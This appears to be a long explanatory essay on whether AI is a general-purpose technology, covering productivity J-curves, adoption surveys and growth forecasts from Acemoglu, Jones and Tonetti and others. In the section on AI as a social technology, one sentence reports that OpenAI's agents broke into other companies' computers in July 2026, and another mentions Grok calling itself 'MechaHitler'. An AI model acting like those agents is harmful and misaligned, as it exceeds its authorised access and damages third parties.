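Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for this hidden investment, US productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the effect than hardware. In 2018 they judged AI's share to be small but growing.

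The gap widened between 2004 and 2017, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. American productivity growth slowed by more than one percentage point after 2004, so hidden investment cannot explain most of the slowdown. In Kendrick's manufacturing data, output per hour rose in every decade during electrification. In a growing economy, the dip may appear only as slower growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary stagnation.

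Someone could also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing figure. Measured productivity in the invented factory would fall in year 2 whether or not the reorganisation later worked. Weak productivity growth after companies adopt AI is therefore not evidence that a boom will follow. Better evidence would be that companies that reorganised early now produce more than similar companies that did not.

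### Is the category useful?

Economists have called so many technologies "general-purpose" that the label may explain less than it seems to. David and Wright report that Richard Lipsey and co-authors used four criteria of their own to compile a list that includes the waterwheel, the factory system, lasers and the internet. Another economist proposed chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may not be long enough to hold so many separate revolutions. They suggest treating some of these technologies as branches of a deeper one.

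The economic historian Alexander Field went further in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), doubting that the concept helps historians at all. The criteria are loose enough for scholars to disagree about what qualifies, and searching for one dominant technology can distract from the many smaller advances that growth usually depends on. Field found in his own research that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States, with gains from many sources, including chemicals and better roads. Crafts similarly concludes that steam never contributed enough to dominate British growth.

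These doubts weaken arguments that infer a timetable from the label alone. None of the three criteria concerns speed. Electrification's 40-year delay came from particular obstacles such as old buildings, unsuitable tools and expensive power, so AI could be a general-purpose technology and still take less time to have its effects. Those who expect AI to be slow need to show that it faces obstacles of similar size. The history of electrification shows what such obstacles look like, and this comparison does not depend on the category of general-purpose technology.

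### Does AI meet the criteria?

Two studies have tried to identify general-purpose technologies without waiting decades. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis (2023) compared emerging technologies by the skills employers asked for in online job ads. Machine learning and related data science looked more likely to qualify than the other candidates. Demand for a skill across many industries is good evidence that the technology is widely used, but weaker evidence that those industries are inventing things with it.

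*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, estimates how many tasks in American jobs a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less without lowering quality. The title refers to both generative pre-trained transformers and general-purpose technologies. Based on ratings by people and GPT-4, about 15 percent of tasks qualified with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent if companies built suitable software around it. The difference is a rough measure of how much depends on further invention by users. These figures describe what is possible, not what employers will do. Similarly, a study in 1900 might have found that motors could drive almost every machine in the country, without showing how many factories would install them.

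AI systems have clearly kept improving, and adoption data can show how fast people are adopting them. The third criterion is the most interesting one for AI because deep learning, the method behind current AI, might also be a new way of inventing things, as Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested in 2018. Electric motors let engineers design better factories but could not do any of the designing. An AI system that does part of the designing could shorten the stage that took longest with electricity, though it would not make owners more willing to scrap a working factory. AI could therefore meet all three criteria and still depart from the pattern of earlier technologies.

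### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans instead compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, each of which lets people use knowledge that others have gathered. They argue that large models are not developing into intelligent agents.

A market price is one example. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, and coffee drinkers buy less without knowing about the frost. The price condenses what thousands of growers and traders know into one number and loses the detail. A bureaucracy does something similar when it sorts people into categories such as "self-employed" or "disabled", which make it possible to tax or help millions of strangers but fit some of them badly. On this account, a language model also loses detail when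 it condenses an enormous body of human writing into a form that people can question and recombine.

The choice of historical comparison changes which effects seem important. Comparing AI to electrification mainly raises questions about productivity gains and how long they take to arrive. Print and bureaucracy changed who could spread ideas and who could make decisions about other people, and societies developed editors, courts and elections partly to deal with the results. Farrell and colleagues therefore ask whether AI will make culture more uniform, and who will profit from the work that went into the training data. These questions matter even if AI never adds much to economic growth.

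The comparison suits a model that answers questions from what it has read. It is less convincing for systems that also learn by trial and error, with a program checking their answers, because some of what they learn was never written down. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, which had no published solutions to condense. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the proofs still drew on published mathematics, as a human mathematician's would have, but that reply makes the model look more like a mathematician than like a library or a market. OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' computers in July 2026, which prices and tax offices do not do.

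## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, reached the mass market in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later, 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 used it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). Three years after IBM released its first personal computer, about 20 percent used a computer.

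Narayanan and Kapoor still deny that AI is spreading unusually fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion also depends on how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day.

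### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
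| Building products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with professionals | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

Products take longer to develop than methods, partly because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. A developer may have to learn how each hospital or law firm works, and privacy rules can stop it from using one client's data to help another. Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because many people have to agree to change at once. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

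Slow adoption also delays better products, because developers improve a product by watching what goes wrong when people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual economic effects however fast AI methods improve.

### A hospital tool and a driverless car

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a medical records software company, built a tool to predict it. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay traces the failure to the training data, which included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

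Suppose that 60 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A tool that misses two thirds of them catches 20. If it also flags 15 percent of the other 940 patients, it raises 141 false alarms, and only about one alert in eight is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes have serious consequences, and they expect the lag to continue.

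Self-driving cars are their main example of a slow feedback loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and that driving produced better data for improving the software again. This process took decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved through a similar loop in hours because it could play against itself without putting anyone at risk.

Driverless cars have since reached the later stages. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by 2026 ran taxis in several American cities. People still drive nearly all of the country's cars, so having a working product has not led to rapid diffusion. But a taxi company has to buy vehicles and get permission to operate, whereas people can use a chatbot on devices they already own.

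### People or hours?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a 2024 survey to show how much estimates of AI's spread depend on the measure. The survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by that August, within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas personal computers had reached 20 percent within three years. But most people used AI only occasionally, so it assisted just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming AI makes each assisted hour 25 percent more productive. They add that chatbots are cheap or free, while computers were expensive, and conclude that by some measures AI may have spread much more slowly than computers did.

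Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the study behind the headlines, copied its questions from a 1984 government survey about computers. A revised version gives these figures:

| | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since first mass-market product | 3 | 2 |
| Workers who used it for their job | 25% | 27% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 5% | 34% |

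Most of AI's lead over computers came from use outside work, where people had to pay for a computer themselves. At work, the two had been adopted at about the same rate, though AI had been on sale for a year less. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revised the figures upwards and concluded that AI had spread faster at work too.

Computers may plausibly have spread faster than AI when measured by hours of use, since many early computer users were secretaries, who may have spent much of the day at the keyboard. This remains untested because Bick and colleagues had to write new questions about hours and have no matching figures for 1984.

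More recently, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over the same period, the share of all work hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If users work average hours, the assisted time per weekly user rose from about 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week, so new users account for roughly three quarters of the growth in assisted hours.

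These hours are estimates based on rough answers. Workers report how many days they used AI and choose a range for the time they spent on it each day. Someone who used AI on five days and chose "15 minutes to 1 hour" could have used it for between 1.25 and 5 hours that week, so the estimate uses the midpoint, just over three hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the survey covers only time spent *actively* using AI. A programmer who spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all afternoon may report less than 15 minutes. As agents improve, this measure will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

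### Firms, spending and tasks

Company figures can differ even more, depending on what they count. An economy might have nine firms of ten people and one firm of 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it themselves, then 10 percent of firms use AI, 91 percent of people work at a firm that uses it, and 30 percent of workers use it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found a similar spread in surveys from the end of 2025, in which 18 percent of firms and 41 percent of workers used AI. According to TechInformed, a third survey suggested that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

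The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the answers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts firms that pay for AI, using data from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of employees. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI helped with.

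| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that paid for AI | over 50% | September 2026 |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | August 2026 |
| Work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | April–June 2026 |
| Tasks for which at least half of the people who do them use AI | under 3% | August 2025–May 2026 |

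The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI has risen from 17.3 percent since November 2025. An older series began at 3.7 percent in 2023, but the two are not comparable because the bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and now asks whether they use it in any business function. AI use is much more common among large firms. In October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

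Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow", which may help explain why AI can seem to be everywhere and still change little. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. Even people who do nearly identical work differ greatly in whether they use it. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Adoption is also low in some work that involves care or safety, where fear of liability may hold people back.

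That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of risky work, but by early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all firms. A clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts as a user, so this figure doesn't show that doctors let AI make medical decisions.

### Effects on profits, jobs and pay

Few companies report large effects so far. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, the share of companies that saw any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent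 and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

Employees are more positive. Among those whose organisations have adopted AI, 65 percent told Gallup in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that people who use AI often find that searching and writing now take up less of their day, though most have noticed no difference in how they work with colleagues. Workers in the FRED data believed AI saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours. An executive might easily miss a gain that small, and some of it may not be real, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

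The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it and 95.7 percent reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But the latest answers predate the much better agents released during 2026, and managers may overlook jobs that their firms never advertised.

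Effects on particular groups could also disappear in these totals. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors reported in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. But exposure is a prediction about which work AI can do. Bick and colleagues found that several exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in actual use across occupations, so part of the decline may have had other causes.

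There is less evidence about pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that, up to 2024, chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than about 1 percent in the occupations they studied. The data end too early to capture the effects of AI agents.

### Do the boldest users set the pace?

In a reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious institutions. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold long meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just type in the treatment plan. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and he says this matches what he sees among colleagues.

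Companies can also take risks with AI. In 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to call itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took the chatbot offline, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys measured different things, and neither figure shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of an AI's answer.

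Alexander is right that people do not wait for their institutions. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*), while only about a quarter of firms reported using any AI. But one employee can rarely redesign a workplace. In Gallup's data, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it a few times a week, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed their organisation's work. Employees who like AI may simply rate their managers more favourably, but manager support is more strongly associated with transformation than with frequent use, as one would expect if transformation requires the organisation's help.

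In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology, describes the spread of generative AI as a familiar process in which early adopters show what a tool can do and most people follow slowly, once its usefulness is clear. On this account, bold users affect the pace mainly by giving everyone else something to copy.

Alexander also argues that who uses AI matters more than average use. He expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hours of use are a poor measure of their influence, because an official could ask a chatbot for a national tariff policy in a single session. Some journalists suspected this had happened in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs resembled a formula that several chatbots recommended, though the government denied it. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several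 times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, which shows that it plans to use AI but not how deeply.

This is the best part of the reply, at least for questions about power and safety. AI companies already use their own models heavily (Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges), and slow adoption in insurance offices doesn't delay that. Growth in the wider economy, however, depends on what millions of ordinary firms do.

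### Would faster learning loosen the limits?

Alexander expects future AI systems to need fewer rounds of feedback, which would make slow feedback loops matter less. He sees no reason for them to stop improving at human efficiency, and notes that people differ enormously in how much they learn from the same experience. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more efficient learner might gain a lot of social knowledge from them.

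A tool that learns from fewer examples could be ready much sooner. At a hospital that sees 500 cases of sepsis a year, a tool that needs 10,000 cases to learn would take 20 years, while one that needs 100 would take about ten weeks. An efficient learner could also pick up an office's unwritten habits in its first weeks, as a new employee does. That would weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for expecting products to take time.

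However, learning a task is quicker than proving that one can do it safely. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet of driverless cars that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 300 million miles without one. A company would therefore need to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are safer. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take six years, however quickly the software learned to drive. Regulators could decide sooner by studying minor crashes, which are more common. They license teenagers after a short test, but they already have the driving records of millions of earlier teenagers.

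Better learning would not by itself change laws or settle who is liable for a mistake. Alexander expects superintelligent systems to help with this too, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. They would already need considerable influence to do that, and whether they would have it is part of what the two sides disagree about.

### How long might deep use take?

The share of work hours that AI assists has grown by about 28 percent a year since 2024. At that rate it would reach half of all hours in late 2034, well after the dates in *AI 2027* but much sooner than if AI spread at the pace of factory electrification. However, most of the growth has come from new users, and eventually there will be none left to add. If every worker used AI as much as today's weekly users do, it would assist only about 16 percent of hours. Growth beyond that would require people to use AI for much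 more of their work.

People could start using AI for more of their work quite quickly. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people only have to make the effort of learning to use AI once. Agents that finish whole projects could also change more work than the hours people spend actively using AI would indicate.

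The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that easy access to a technology does not quickly change how work is organised. It gives less support to their doubts about the speed of adoption, since generative AI gained more users in its first few years than computers did. Their forecast that reorganising work will take decades still rests mainly on earlier technologies, because four years of data cannot show how long it will take.

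## How much economic growth does each view predict?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. Some economists expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that. Others think it could push growth to 30 percent a year, which would double the economy about every 2.6 years. Most of these economists use the same kind of model, which treats the economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. Their predictions differ because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how much it will save on each, and whether some essential tasks will always need people.

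### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it. The calculation has four steps:

1. AI could do or help with about 20 percent of the work in the American economy.
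2. Within ten years, companies will find AI profitable for about 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total.
3. Where companies use AI, it will cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so total costs on those tasks fall by about 14.4 percent.
4. The gain in productivity is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66 percent over ten years.

Of every $1,000 the economy spends on production, $46 goes on the affected tasks, and AI saves $6.60 of that $46. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at about 0.07 percentage points a year and places it at the sceptical end of the research.

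Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. The 20 percent comes from the task ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, the 23 percent from a study of image-recognition systems that companies would have to build for each job, and the 27 percent from experiments with early writing and customer-service tools. Agents now finish day-long programming jobs, and one general model can do work that used to need a custom system. In the second quarter of 2026, AI already assisted 6.3 percent of American work hours. That figure includes uses that save no money, so it is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, but it suggests that 4.6 percent is too low for 2034.

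Raising one input at a time shows how much each matters. The new values are only illustrations, though the first is close to the higher estimates in *GPTs are GPTs*.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Cost savings | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| AI can help with half of all work | 11.5% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 0.16 |
| Half of those uses are also profitable | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 0.35 |
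| Savings are also twice as large | 25% | 28.8% | 7.2% | 0.70 |

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Anthropic's researchers later estimated 1.1 points from the models then available, assuming their use spreads fully within a decade, TIME reports. That is about 16 times Acemoglu's figure, but growth would still be within its twentieth-century range.

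Multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the cost saving on those tasks works only for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster scientific progress. If AI made a large part of the economy's work almost free, the effect on growth would depend on how much people still needed the rest of the work.

### The weak-link argument

Economists call a task a weak link if it limits the whole product however well the other tasks are done. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else worked. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. Charles Jones also developed the 1995 growth model that researchers now use to study self-improving software.

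Suppose that all output requires two kinds of task, A and B, with equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one half. If today's amount of each is 1, then

output = 1 / (½/A + ½/B)

Doubling A raises output by a third, but even free and unlimited A only doubles it. A fixed supply of computing power could limit AI research in the same way. By the time A has grown a hundredfold, customers spend 99 percent of their money on B. These figures assume that the number of people doing B stays the same. If everyone who used to do A moved to B, output would reach four times its original level but would still be finite.

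More generally, with this elasticity, making some tasks free multiplies output by 1 divided by the share of costs that the remaining tasks account for today. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes tasks harder to substitute and the gains smaller:

| Share of today's costs that AI does not make free | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (AI does all software work) | × 1.02 | × 1.01 |
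| 67% (AI does all cognitive work) | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.3 |
| 10% | × 10 | × 2.7 |
| 1% | × 100 | × 7.2 |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Forecasters using the same formula will therefore predict a moderate gain if they expect nurses, electricians and negotiators to remain necessary, and an enormous one if they expect machines to replace them too.

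The formula also depends on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates both below and above 1. At 1 or more, making even a single task free would in theory make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti treat this absurd result as a reason to think the true value is below 1. Computers provide some evidence for a lower value. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that a modern desktop has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

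### How weak links slow an explosion

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, using a model in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas make further automation possible. They estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, growth rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

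They then let machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, and at that point the equations no longer apply, as with those for self-improving software. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, which is how fast they assume people get better at their work.

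The historical data behind these simulations are less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the gap of 3.6 points for business as a whole shrinks to 0.1.

Weak links protect people from sudden economic change, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to even one link can do great harm. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at programming could still help someone attack the financial system.

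### When could growth explode?

In a standard growth model, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. If machines earn 40 percent of income, output rises by about 32 percent. Because companies cannot build workers, investment in machines has diminishing returns.

AI that could do everything workers do would remove this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, base much of their case on this possibility. Companies could produce AI workers as they produce other equipment, and doubling both would double output. The economy would then grow at

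share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − share of equipment that wears out

Suppose companies reinvest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of equipment wears out each year. If a dollar of equipment produces 40 cents a year, roughly as it does now, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 percent. Growth would still be 3 percent if AI workers also produced 40 cents a year per dollar invested, so being able to build workers is not enough for explosive growth. But if an AI worker costs $50,000 to build and produces $100,000 a year, each dollar invested produces $2 a year, and growth is 35 percent.

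Growth accelerates further if some of the AI workers do research. Their discoveries raise the output of each dollar of equipment, and the extra output pays for more AI researchers. Something similar may have happened for much of history, when larger harvests fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback ended when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

GATE, a model that Erdil and others at Epoch AI published in 2025, also includes the cost of reaching full automation. In the model, investors decide how much of the economy's output to spend on chips and AI development, the extra computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting income pays for more chips. Growth can therefore speed up before AI can do everything. The timing depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate the harder tasks.

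Erdil and Besiroglu raise serious objections to their own case. Governments might restrict AI, and energy, land or raw materials might run short. Some tasks might stay with people because AI can't do them, or because customers prefer a human priest or athlete. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. That forecast assumes such AI is built, so the overall probability must be lower.

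The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5 percent over the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list what double-digit growth would require:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
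- AI-assisted cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

They suggest starting with how much richer people will be rather than with growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent.

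Their last condition may not be necessary. Korinek and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, put three sets of inputs into one model with an elasticity of one half. In the modest case, AI does 4 percent of tasks by 2030 and the economy is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. In the middle case, it is 8.3 percent larger. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is 32 percent larger, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in all three cases. Almost all the growth in the extreme case comes from the amount of work AI does directly, although Anthropic says AI would probably have to improve itself to become that capable.

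The model runs only to 2030, so it does not show whether growth of 15 percent could last. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others argued that it underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. The researchers give no probabilities for the three cases.

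### What do economists and AI experts expect?

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast American growth as they actually expected it, and then again on the assumption of "rapid" progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as they do them. The figures are median forecasts of yearly growth over the late 2020s and late 2040s:

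| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average. Their growth forecast for the late 2040s in that scenario had a wide range, from 1 to 7 percent. At the median, the economy would be growing only one percentage point faster than they otherwise expect, some twenty years after machines surpass people at most work. Many cited the decades that companies took to benefit from electricity and computers. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of power and chips to hold growth back, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that several saw no precedent for sustained double-digit growth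 in a rich country.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. More progress on benchmarks may therefore not change many economists' forecasts.

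The survey ended before most of the AI advances of 2026. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* asked 94 economists in October about the next decade, and 54 percent expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all of the G20 economies. But "significant" could mean half a percentage point a year or five points.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

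Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent average between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

Productivity growth was uneven over the year. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest in six years. Growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent.

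The figures also change as more data come in. In November the bureau had put productivity growth at 3.6 percent for the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and 2.1 percent for the whole year (the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It later revised the quarterly figure by 1.3 points, almost 20 times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicted, so nobody could detect an effect that small in these statistics.

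Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours. If they turned all of that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to economic growth since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The real figure could be lower, because such estimates are often too high, or higher, because they miss work that agents do unsupervised.

AI's effect on growth is hard to separate from other influences. The faster growth since 2019 began before ChatGPT, and the pandemic changed how people work and which businesses survived. Spending on data centres raises output while companies build them, whether or not AI makes its users more productive. Companies may also be reorganising in ways that hold measured productivity down for now, as the J-curve predicts.

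### Which observations would favour each forecast?

It will take a long time to tell from total growth which view is right. In the simulation where Jones and Tonetti let machines improve at their historical rate, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or never does the last 3 percent. Korinek is more hopeful about getting early evidence. He told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. But in his team's model, the three cases diverge mostly after 2027.

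Researchers can test Acemoglu's forecast by measuring how much companies save on the tasks they give to AI, without waiting for national statistics. If AI cut total costs by 30 percent on a tenth of the economy's work, the gain would be 3 percent, more than four times his estimate. Savings that stayed near 14 percent on a small share of tasks would support his forecast.

Data on prices and spending would show how much weak links limit growth. If they limit it a lot, AI-produced services should become very cheap while people spend a growing share of their income on care, repairs and other work that AI can't do. If people instead switch to cheap AI alternatives, such as a chatbot in place of a therapist, the elasticity of substitution is higher than Jones and Tonetti assume, and growth could speed up much sooner.

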